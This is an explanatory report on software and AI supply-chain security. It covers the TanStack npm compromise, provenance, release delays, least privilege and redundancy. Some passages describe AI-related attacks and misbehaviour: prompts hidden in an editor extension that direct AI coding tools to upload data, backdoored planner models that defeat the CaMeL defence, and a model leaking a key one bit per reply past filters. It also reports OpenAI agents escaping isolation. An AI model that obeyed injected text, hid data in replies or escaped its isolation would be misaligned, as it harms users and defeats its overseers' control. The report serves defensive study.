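Outsiders reported the attack, though the postmortem is inconsistent about who and when. According to its summary, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity did so within 20 minutes, but its timeline has someone using the name carlini posting a full analysis at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack began to respond about ten minutes later. It couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't allow this once other packages depend on them, so it had to wait for npm's staff.

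React Router had 12.7 million downloads a week, so about 38,000 would have fallen in that half-hour, although many would have been of older versions. TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions. It considered itself lucky that the attacker broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the risky trigger, turned off its caches and pinned the outside tools in its pipeline to exact versions. GitHub had warned about that trigger for years.

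### Mistral AI and OpenAI

The TanStack attack was part of the May wave of self-spreading malware that also infected Mistral's libraries and the devices of two OpenAI employees. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The malicious versions of its libraries were available for a few hours. Those on npm did nothing because they referred to a file that didn't exist, but the one on PyPI stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program imported it.

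GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* notes that Mistral's public repository contains no commit, tag or release run for the malicious PyPI version. If Mistral's genuine releases carried provenance records, anyone who accepted only packages with a record from Mistral's release workflow would have rejected that version. The same rule would not have stopped the TanStack packages.

The malware took limited credential material from OpenAI's internal code repositories, according to the company's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. An attacker who stole one could give a fake ChatGPT app a valid OpenAI signature. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done this or accessed user data. It replaced the certificates anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

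OpenAI didn't revoke the old Mac certificate at once, because that could have stopped people from installing and opening genuine apps. In the meantime, it relied on Apple's separate approval, which a Mac app needs to open without a warning. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse approval to new apps signed with the old certificate, so a fake app would have had a valid signature but no approval.

OpenAI had been introducing software that checks the provenance of new packages and a rule that delays installing very recent releases. The two devices had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The delay, rather than the provenance check, would almost certainly have prevented it, because the TanStack packages had valid provenance.

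### Did provenance fail?

VentureBeat reported that every malicious TanStack version carried a valid SLSA level 3 provenance record, and concluded that the provenance was real even though the packages were poisoned. If that were right, the highest SLSA build level would have offered no protection against the attack it is meant to stop.

SLSA (2026) disputes the level claimed for these records. The records were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The attack depended on one job altering a cache that another job used, and on a build gaining access to the identity used to sign its provenance. Level 3 forbids both. SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its framework, but its published requirements and TanStack's public account of the attack support it on this point.

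SLSA also argues that the provenance records were accurate. They listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines, and the malicious code had run there. In its view, provenance worked as intended, but people had mistaken a record of where a build ran for an assurance that the build was safe.

This assessment seems right about where the build ran, but a bit generous about what went into the package. A user who reads that a package came from a certain version of the source code will naturally assume that its contents did too. The record was therefore misleading, because the malicious packages contained a 2.3-megabyte file that was not part of the project's source. Level 2 leaves room for this because the project's own jobs control the build environment, and the platform signs the record without isolating the build from them.

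Level 3 would still have left gaps. SLSA acknowledges that it has no rule against running strangers' code in a privileged job, which was the original mistake and which attackers also use to steal credentials. On GitHub, a project reaches level 3 by using a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, so every project that uses the workflow has to trust whoever controls it. Isolation also doesn't protect against malicious code that a maintainer has already accepted into the source. The XZ attacker was a maintainer, so even a faultless build platform would have produced an accurate record of how the backdoored release was built. SLSA has separate levels for source code, which cover matters such as whether a second person reviewed a change.

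A stricter policy requiring the TanStack provenance records to show the expected repository, workflow and build service would still have accepted all 84 versions. The only anomaly was that both workflow runs had failed, and SLSA notes that standard provenance tools don't check for this.

GitHub has since changed its system. From June 2026, less trusted jobs can read a shared cache but can't alter it, and the standard tool for fetching code refuses changes proposed by strangers in the riskiest kinds of job unless a project opts out. Maintainers can also set npm to hold each release until a person approves it with a second login factor. With that setting, the stolen identity token alone would not have been enough to publish anything.

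### DigiNotar and public logs

Sigstore's signature log follows a design that web browsers adopted after a failure in 2011. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. Browsers recognised many authorities and generally accepted a certificate for any address from any of them, so each authority was a trusted component for the whole web.

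In the summer of 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google, mostly from Iran, and investigators later counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had received it. Its signature was valid, so most browsers showed no warning.

DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and made no public announcement. The Google certificate was discovered at the end of August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why the Chrome browser was giving him a warning. Chrome gave the warning because it contained a short list of the keys that Google really used, a protection that hardly any other website had. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates,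 and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Google could have found the false certificate in July if it could have seen every certificate issued in its name. Engineers at Google therefore proposed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities add the certificates they issue to public logs. The major browsers now reject most certificates that lack evidence of logging.

A log is only useful if its operator can't quietly remove or change an entry. To prevent this, the log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs,

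parent = H(left child, right child),

and repeats this until one hash is left, the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so the people who watch a log also need to compare roots.

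Public logs make a false entry visible, but somebody still has to recognise it as false. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. The first dated from February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates, but it had not set up adequate alerts for this address.

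TanStack had a similar gap. The malicious releases were public on npm and their signatures in Sigstore's log, but the maintainers weren't watching npm or the log. Only they could be sure that no release was due that evening. According to SLSA, an automatic alert for any release from a failed workflow run would have reached them within minutes. The retailer couldn't have done this for them, since releases it doesn't expect are ordinary for it.

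### Why weights are harder to vouch for

A user who doubts a package's provenance record can have the package rebuilt from its source and compare the hashes. This usually doesn't work for a trained model. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can reproduce trained weights bit for bit, so a matching hash can't show whether the maker produced the weights by the procedure in the provenance record.

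Repeating a training run can produce different weights because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that train models keep more digits, but they perform thousands of additions at once, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and which part of the calculation finishes first. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so tiny differences grow.

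The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that developers publish a model's components with build instructions, so that users can create the final model themselves and verify it with a checksum, a kind of hash. Few users could afford to do this for a model that takes months to train, and those who did would probably get a different checksum from the developer's even if the developer was honest.

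Developers can often reproduce a training run exactly, however, if they use the same chips and software and fix the order of the additions, although this slows training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results on three different Nvidia chips by computing with extra precision and recording how to round the doubtful cases. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

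Some later steps in preparing a model are repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model from one format to another typically gives the same output every time. The retailer could check a volunteer's GGUF file by repeating the conversion with the same tool and settings and comparing the results. It could also skip the comparison and use the copy it converted itself.

A model's maker could publish a signed training record that lists hashes of the data, code, settings and finished weights. Publishing the record would commit the maker to a specific account before anyone had found a problem, though it would not show that the account is true. If researchers later discovered a set of poisoned documents, they could ask the maker for the training data, check it against the hashes and find out which models had trained on those documents.

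Recording a model's ancestry is also difficult. A developer may merge two models from different companies, add an adapter from a third and then train the result on outputs from a fourth company's model. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related format for signed records, can't represent such histories.

Proofs of training are meant to show that a model's training record is true. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues had the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and later researchers showed that an attacker can use this tolerance to pass off a false history with less computation than real training takes.

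The method is also better suited to settling who trained a model, the problem Jia and colleagues wanted to solve, than to detecting backdoors. A thief would have to fake nearly all of the model's training history, but someone planting a backdoor may need to falsify very little of it. Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals, and the trainer secretly added poisoned data in only one. A verifier who repeats 100 intervals chosen at random has a 1% chance of including that one. If the poison is spread over 100 intervals, the chance of including at least one rises to 63%, but the effect in each may then be small enough to fall within the tolerance.

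A zero-knowledge proof avoids both the sampling and the tolerance. It lets the trainer prove that every step followed the agreed procedure without revealing the data, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported that their system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take over three months, and a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters.

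Even a perfect proof would show only that the maker trained the model on the stated data. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, models learned a hidden response from texts that never contained it, which suggests that someone reading the data might not recognise the poison.

### Who signs, and who has to

Few model makers seem to sign their releases, though Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since 2025. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), by Schorlemmer and colleagues, found that signatures were rare on Hugging Face, while nearly all packages had one on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires them. The study predates the OpenSSF specification, so the share of signed models on Hugging Face may have risen since. But the comparison suggests that a hub's rules matter more than the quality of the signing tools. A signature protects users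 only if the program that loads the model checks it.

The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for models and datasets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require and maintain a bill of materials for AI as well as one for software, though it describes the AI versions as still emerging. It also advises them to keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. The Centre warns that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication.

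An inventory can also miss malicious components. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malicious file in the TanStack packages was missing from their declared contents, and an extra dependency ran once and left no trace in the folder of installed packages. An inventory based on the declared contents would have missed the file, and one based on the folder would have missed the dependency. Either would still have listed the TanStack packages' version numbers, which are enough for an operator to identify the machines that need cleaning.

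European law requires more than this guidance does, though it does not require signatures on models. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of software and connected products to draw up a software bill of materials, but it has to cover only top-level dependencies. In Cesarano and Monperrus' reference stack, that would be at most 4,664 of 11,508 packages. FutureSearch got the malicious LiteLLM through another package, so a list of only top-level dependencies would not have included it.

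The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document their training process and the origin of their data, and to publish a summary of what they trained on. It exempts most freely licensed open models from the detailed documentation, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The retailer's base model, which it downloaded from a public hub, may well be exempt. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, they will also call for measures against poisoned data and models, but they leave the choice of measures largely to the provider.

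In the United States, the TanStack compromise triggered a binding duty for federal civilian agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which those agencies must deal with by a deadline. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)* gives the deadline as 10 June 2026, 30 days after the attack. An agency without an inventory would have had to spend part of that time finding out whether it used TanStack.

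## Limiting what a compromised component can do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends several design principles for secure systems, including least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires.

An engineer who follows this principle asks what an attacker could do with a compromised component, and removes every permission the component doesn't need. The engineer can do this without knowing whether the component is compromised. The retailer can list what its base model is allowed to read and change, even though it can't prove that the model is free of backdoors.

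Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because normal use doesn't reveal a mistake that opens a forbidden path. Normal users never try the path, so somebody has to find the mistake by reading the code, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. Least privilege helps by shrinking the trusted computing base for each rule. In the earlier illustration, 200 components with a 0.1% yearly chance of failure gave an 18% chance that at least one would fail. If only 20 of them can reach the retailer's keys, the chance that a failure exposes the keys is about 2%, even though each component is as likely to fail as before.

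### The assistant with a bad part in it

Suppose that each part of the retailer's assistant in turn is malicious. The damage depends on what else the retailer keeps within its reach.

| Malicious part | Damage if everything shares one environment | Damage with least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Steals the publishing password and cloud keys | Passes a bad package |
| Tokenizer code | Steals API keys and files from the server | Garbles or alters the text of conversations |
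| Inference server | Sends every conversation to a stranger | Alters replies, but can't contact a stranger |
| Gateway library | Leaks every provider's key and all conversations | Leaks keys that have spending limits and expire soon |
| Base model or adapter | Reads any customer's record and gives bad answers | Reads the logged-in customer's record and gives bad answers |

The retailer's first job is to remove the secrets from the scanner's environment. After the altered Trivy scanner took LiteLLM's publishing password, Dholakia and Jaff planned to split the pipeline into four isolated parts for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. If their account of the theft is right, this separation alone would have prevented it, even with the malicious scanner installed.

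Narrowing the permissions of the remaining credentials limits what a thief can do with them. A key that can only read one database cannot be used to copy another. If the cloud key stolen from the European Commission had been restricted to the task it was needed for, the attackers might have copied much less.

Short-lived credentials help if the thief can't use them immediately. Five days passed between the attack on Trivy and the malicious LiteLLM releases, so a token that expired within minutes would probably have been useless by then. But TanStack's publishing tokens were already short-lived, and the malware used them right away. Requiring a person to approve each release, as npm now allows, guards against such immediate use. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to a lock that needs two keys.

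### Pinning by hash

A pipeline that identified Trivy's wrapper program by the hash of its code would have kept running the old code when the attackers moved the version tags. Pinning by version number wouldn't have been enough, because the attackers could change which code a version number referred to.

Pinning only some dependencies may do harm. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated 12 months of updates for projects that use npm, the main JavaScript registry, and compared those that pinned their direct dependencies with those that accepted new versions automatically. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, direct and indirect combined, pinning the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the data were that large.

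He and colleagues attribute the result to how npm selects versions. It tries to install one copy of a package for several others to share. If a pin rules out the shared version, npm installs a second copy. The extra copies presumably bring in more indirect dependencies that still update freely.

The retailer can avoid this problem with a lock file that fixes the version of every direct and indirect dependency. It should also record their hashes and stop the pipeline from regenerating the file automatically, since that would pull in new versions. Lock files don't protect a library's users, though. By He and colleagues' estimate, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their pinned dependencies on to users.

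### Waiting before installing a new release

Pinned dependencies still need updating eventually. A release delay, or cooldown, makes the update tool ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time, in the hope that someone will have found any malware by then.

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured how well a delay before installing new releases would have worked in 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, including those on LiteLLM and Telnyx. In each attack, the attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay 40. Those 40 were all removed within two and a half days, so a three-day delay would have kept out just as many. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

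The delay achieves this only if it is strict. By default, pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, installs a release newer than the delay allows if no older version fits the requested range.

Santos-Grueiro compared the delay with a pnpm setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. The setting flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases. A one-day delay, which doesn't depend on such evidence, would have stopped about twice as many. The setting flagged none of the malicious LiteLLM or Telnyx releases, because neither package had any evidence of origin before the attack. It also blocked a security fix for semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, because a maintainer had published the fix by hand.

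Few projects used delays while they were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 set a delay between July 2025 and April 2026, most often seven days. GitHub made a three-day delay the default in July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, GitHub, 2026).

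GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports this default with a review of 21 incidents, but acknowledges that a delay does little against a dormant backdoor. Seven days would have been far too short for the XZ and Orion backdoors. The blog post *Dependency cooldowns* points out that a delay wouldn't have helped with Trivy's moved tags either, because no new version was involved. Even a tool that checked the date could have missed the change. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that for GitHub wrappers, Dependabot counts the delay from the date recorded in the code's history, and the Trivy attackers had copied old dates.

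*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who delay installing new releases rely on others to install the bad ones first, which raises the question of what happens if everybody waits. The earlier cases partly support this objection. Researchers caught the Tensorlake malware within minutes, probably before it had many victims, but FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware only after installing it.

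The other objection, made by insanitybit (2025) in *on dependency cooldowns*, is that delays look effective because attackers currently expect their targets to update quickly. If most targets waited a week, attackers could write malware that did nothing for the first week. Waiting would make the attack more likely to fail, since scanners would have longer to find the malware and the stolen password might stop working. Still, the figure of 40 out of 41 describes past attacks and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

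### What the delay costs

When a new release fixes a security flaw, attackers can exploit the flaw for as long as a user delays installing it, as Willison notes. In April 2026, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the fix came out at the same time as the disclosure, a user who waited three days to install it would have been exposed to active attacks for at least a day and a half.

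Most fixes are less urgent. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that 83.1% of npm vulnerabilities were fixed before the main vulnerability databases published them, and that the median fix came 19 days earlier. A project that waited seven days to install a fix would therefore typically have had it before most attackers knew about the flaw, although some may have worked out the flaw from the fix. Many projects also take far longer to update than any deliberate delay. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that many Java projects adopted security releases very late even when they used Dependabot, because a developer still had to accept each proposed update. A three-day delay adds little exposure for a project that takes months to update, but a lot for one that normally updates within hours.

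The table compares the two risks by the expected number of break-ins over 100 years. Suppose a retailer that installed every release at once would install a malicious one every ten years. Suppose also that it needs five urgent security fixes a year, and that each day without one of them carries a 0.5% chance of a break-in. These figures are illustrative. Only the proportion of malicious releases that each delay keeps out comes from Santos-Grueiro's data.

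| Delay | From malicious releases | From late security fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One day | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Three days | 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Seven days | 0.2 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| Three days, with security fixes exempt | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

On these figures, delaying every release by seven days is worse than no delay, and exempting security fixes matters more than choosing the right number of days. Dependabot exempts them by proposing a security update as soon as an advisory about the flaw is published, so an attacker can't avoid the delay just by describing a malicious release as a security fix. But a fix released before any advisory has to wait like any other release. If this happened to one urgent fix in five, the total in the last row would rise to 1.7.

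### Isolated loading and outgoing connections

If the retailer has to use a pickle file, it can load the file in a temporary container with no keys, network connection or access to other files, convert the weights to safetensors, then delete the container. Any malicious code would still run, but it would have nothing to steal and no way to contact anyone. A container also limited what Saraf and Balassiano could reach on Google's service. The converted weights may still contain a backdoor.

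The retailer can also restrict where each program may connect. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what a program may do and refuse everything else, because a forgotten entry causes a visible failure instead of an unnoticed hole. A scanner, for example, needs to reach its list of known flaws and little else. The altered Trivy and the malicious LiteLLM versions both had to send stolen passwords somewhere, so a list of permitted destinations would probably have stopped them. A lack of internet access also protected some of SolarWinds' customers.

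A list of permitted network destinations doesn't stop an attacker who can use one of them. The prompts hidden in Trivy's editor extension instructed AI coding tools to upload their findings to GitHub, a site most developers can't block. The TanStack malware published to npm, which was also the release workflow's intended destination.

### Separating a model's decisions from its authority

An AI agent complicates these restrictions because it decides which tools to use after reading text from many sources. An attacker can use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates choosing actions from reading untrusted text.

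*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planning model's program and stores the quarantined model's answers as values that the planning model doesn't receive.

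Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to email them a summary of a seller's messages about their parcel. The planning model writes three steps:

1. fetch the seller's messages about this order;
2. have the quarantined model summarise them;
3. send the summary to the customer's address on file.

If one of the messages contains an instruction to send the customer's records to a stranger, it may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But the model can't add a step to the plan or change the address, because the plan was complete before any model read the message.

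The plan alone wouldn't protect a customer who asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the seller's message gave, because an attacker could supply that address without changing any step. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a policy before using a tool. The retailer's policy could forbid sending order details to an address taken from a message.

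*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version of this guarantee for a small programming language that can express CaMeL's design. If the program labels some data as untrusted, changing that data can't change any value the program treats as trusted. The proof covers the design but not all the code in a working system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) calls for a machine-checked proof and warns that secrets could still leak through the time a program takes to run.

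CaMeL seems to cause a fairly small drop in the number of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injection attacks there, with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop as "comparatively modest" and CaMeL as substantially more secure than three simpler defences.

CaMeL could be much less useful to some companies, because it must plan before it reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this rules out tasks whose steps are in that text. For instance, an assistant couldn't follow a return procedure that a supplier had emailed.

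CaMeL also trusts the planning model. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in its weights, a date or an ordinary phrase in the customer's request could make it write a malicious plan. An altered chat template could do the same. The interpreter would still enforce its policies but would carry out anything they allowed. *PACE* (2026) adds that in many real systems the planning model reads descriptions of tools and other components, and an attacker may have written those descriptions.

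CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem for the retailer because its users are members of the public. The tool that fetches records should therefore take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any identity in the plan. The retailer could also use the model with the best-documented origin for planning and keep models of less certain origin in quarantine, where a backdoor can corrupt an answer but can't determine which action the system takes.

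### Harm through permitted output

A poisoned model can do damage without exceeding its permissions. If a retailer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that they are entitled to a refund, it is writing a reply, which it is permitted to do. The retailer can take this decision away from the model by having an ordinary program calculate refunds from the order and the company's terms. It can't do this for every piece of advice, because there is often no formula for the right answer.

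Coding assistants raise the same problem in a worse form. A sandbox around one of the sleeper-agent models wouldn't help once an engineer had accepted its insecure code and run it on a server with access to customer data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) observes that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The permissions of whoever acts on the text matter as much as the model's own.

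Permitted output can also carry secrets. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. This is very hard if the program may send any messages at all. Suppose a model has seen a 40-character key with 64 possibilities for each character, which makes 240 bits. The model could reveal one bit per reply by choosing between "sorry" and "apologies", and an attacker who collected 240 replies would have the whole key. No filter would find anything suspicious in any one reply. Keeping the key away from the model is therefore safer than watching what the model writes.

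### The boundary is a trusted component

Containers, network filters, permission systems and CaMeL's interpreter can break the security policy if they fail, so they belong in the trusted computing base. If the retailer adds three such components to the 20 that can already reach its keys, the yearly chance of exposure rises from 2% to about 2.3%, still far below 18%. But one flaw in the container software could open every container, and a badly written permission can do as much damage as malware.

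Testing a boundary is easier than testing a model. The retailer can replace each component with a harmless program that tries to read a planted fake key and contact an outside server. This shows whether those particular routes are open, but not whether others are.

Companies often let isolated machines install software from an internal package store instead of the open internet. The store usually has to connect to both the isolated machines and the outside world, so the isolation depends on it. SC Media reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of isolation by a route that included the company's trusted internal package infrastructure. A company with such a store should give isolated machines only the access they need to download approved packages, and should monitor and patch the store as part of the isolation boundary.

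## Checking a component against independent ones

A component with few permissions can still give a wrong result, and nobody may notice if there is nothing to compare it with. The retailer could have a second component do the same job, and act only when the two results agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early systems of this kind. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. On part of the Swedish railway, signals turned red if the outputs of two control programs differed.

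### From one failure to several

Suppose the pipeline publishes only what two scanners have passed, and each misses a bad package with probability p. As with two managers who must both approve a payment, the chance that both fail is p² if they fail independently, or 0.01% when p is 1%. However, the pipeline now stops whenever either scanner raises a false alarm. With three scanners and a majority vote it can keep running when one is wrong, and the vote fails with probability

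3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which is about 0.03% when p is 1%.

Both figures hold only if the scanners fail independently. If the second scanner misses everything the first one misses, the pair fails 1% of the time, as often as the first alone.

Redundancy protects results, but it also gives secrets more ways to leak. If each model has a 1% chance of leaking a customer's record, letting three models read it raises the chance of a leak to about 3%. Extra models could therefore help the retailer enforce its rule about refunds but make its rule about customers' records harder to enforce.

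### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's compiler put a backdoor into programs whose source was clean. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) develops a check for this attack from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. In the simplest case, compiler A is supposed to have been built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself. The tester also needs a compiler T from a different origin.

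1. Compile A's source with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the original binary of A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will not match A, because T translates code in its own way. But two compilers can turn a program that adds 2 and 2 into different binaries that both print 4. Stage 1 and A are also binaries of the same program, in this case a compiler, so given the same input they should produce the same binary.

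If A contains Thompson's backdoor, its binary includes code that is missing from its source. Unless the attacker has also compromised T, stage 1 and stage 2 won't contain that code, so the backdoor will show up as a mismatch between stage 2 and A.

T must have a different origin from the compiler being checked. Many compiler developers already have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the output stops changing. Wheeler points out that a compromised compiler can pass this test, because each copy inserts the backdoor into the next.

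The method rests on several assumptions:

- T, the computers and the comparison program contain nothing that would alter the result. Wheeler calls them "trusted", meaning that there is justified confidence in them, so in the terms used here they must be trustworthy.
- T interprets the language in the way A's source requires, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler that A's source describes always gives the same output for the same input.
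- The tester has the right source and settings. Wheeler found that organisations often hadn't recorded enough to reproduce their own binaries.

T only has to compile one program, so it can be slow and limited, and a simple compiler is easier to inspect. Other people can repeat the test with other compilers, and the attacker would need to have compromised all of them to avoid detection. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler deliberately corrupted for the test.

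A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source. An independent rebuild could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which entered during the build, if Orion's builds were repeatable. It would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, which was already in the files the distributions used to build the library. The method also doesn't work for model weights, because repeating a training run seldom produces the same bits.

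### Byzantine agreement

Double-compiling needs only one comparison in one place, but when several machines have to reach a decision together, a compromised machine can send different answers to different machines. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors, and proves that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f arbitrarily faulty ones. This bound applies to the standard setting, in which messages are unsigned but arrive correctly, the receiver knows who sent each one, and missing messages can be detected.

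Suppose a release server sends the hash of an approved package to several build machines. The honest machines must all accept the same hash. If the server is also honest, that hash must be the one it sent.

With f = 1, a group of three is too small. Suppose machine 1 receives hash A from the server, and machine 2 reports that it received hash B. Either machine 2 is compromised, or the server is and sent two different hashes. Machine 1 can't tell which, because it sees the same messages in both cases. It must accept A if the server is honest, so it must also accept A if the server is compromised. By the same reasoning, machine 2 must accept B if it really received B. A compromised server can therefore make two honest machines install different packages.

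Adding a third build machine brings the group to four and solves the problem. Each machine sends the other two the value it received, then takes the majority of the three values it has.

- If the server is honest and machine 3 is compromised, machine 1 has A from the server, A from machine 2 and an arbitrary value from machine 3. The majority is A, and machine 2 reaches the same result.
- If the server is compromised and sends A, B and C to the three machines, every machine ends up with A, B and C. There is no majority, so they all follow an agreed default, such as installing nothing.

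Signatures make this easier. If the server signs its messages, machine 2 can't invent a message from it, and two different signed hashes prove that the server is at fault. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can be solved for any number of traitors if signatures can't be forged.

Agreement doesn't make the package safe, because if an honest server approves a poisoned release, every machine will install it. Faulty members also count toward the bound whatever the cause, so if all four run the same compromised library, four may fail at once instead of one.

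### The common-cause correction

A simple formula shows how much a shared cause matters. Let each of two components fail with probability p, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause they share. The shared cause strikes with probability βp and disables both. Each component also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and those failures are independent. Ignoring the tiny overlap between the two kinds of failure, both components fail with probability of about

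βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1% and β is 10%, the probability of a double failure is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.108%. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.01%, so a shared cause behind a tenth of the failures makes a double failure about 11 times as likely.

Nearly all of the 0.108% comes from the first term, which adding more components doesn't reduce. A third component that shares the same cause lowers the chance that all fail from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas halving β with only two components lowers it to 0.059%. Better components also help less than one might expect. If p falls to 0.1%, a double failure becomes about 100 times as likely as the independent estimate, because the independent term shrinks much faster than the shared one.

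An attacker who wants to defeat both components will look for whatever they share, so a shared cause that accounts for 10% of accidental failures could account for nearly all successful attacks.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the engineers' assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

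Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, originally from an aerospace company. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. A program entered the experiment after passing 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

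The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 126 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual count was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction and rejected independence for these programs.

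The students' shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Several students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line, and four wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. The common faults the researchers examined involved programs from both universities, so contact between students is unlikely to explain them. They probably arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

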